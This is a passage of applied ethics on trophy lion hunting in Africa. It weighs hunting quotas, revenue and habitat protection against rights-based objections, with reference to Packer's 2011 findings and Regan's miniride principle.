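Whether premise 3 is true depends on the number of lions killed. Craig Packer and colleagues found in 2011 that heavy trophy hunting had driven lion declines in Tanzania's hunting areas, and they recommended a limit of one lion a year for every 2,000 square kilometres. Lindsey's team calculated that under a similar limit, hunting would become unprofitable on only about 7,000 square kilometres instead of 60,000. Hunters could therefore kill far fewer lions while preserving most of the benefit to land.

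Premise 4 is the ethical premise, so data on lion numbers and revenue can't establish it. Consequentialists will accept it if the first three premises hold and the surviving lions benefit enough. Someone with a strict constraint against killing lions will reject it, since the hunter pays to kill a particular lion and the habitat benefits other animals. Regan's miniride principle does little to support the hunters, because habitat loss usually posed no danger that year to the lion they shot.

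Refusing to sell hunts does more harm in Africa than in Texas. A Texas rancher who stops breeding oryx does not harm the animals that are never born. But if an African hunting company leaves and herders move in with their cattle, the herders may poison or spear living lions. An opponent of hunting would not be killing the lions, but would have good reason to raise the money for that land before the hunters leave.
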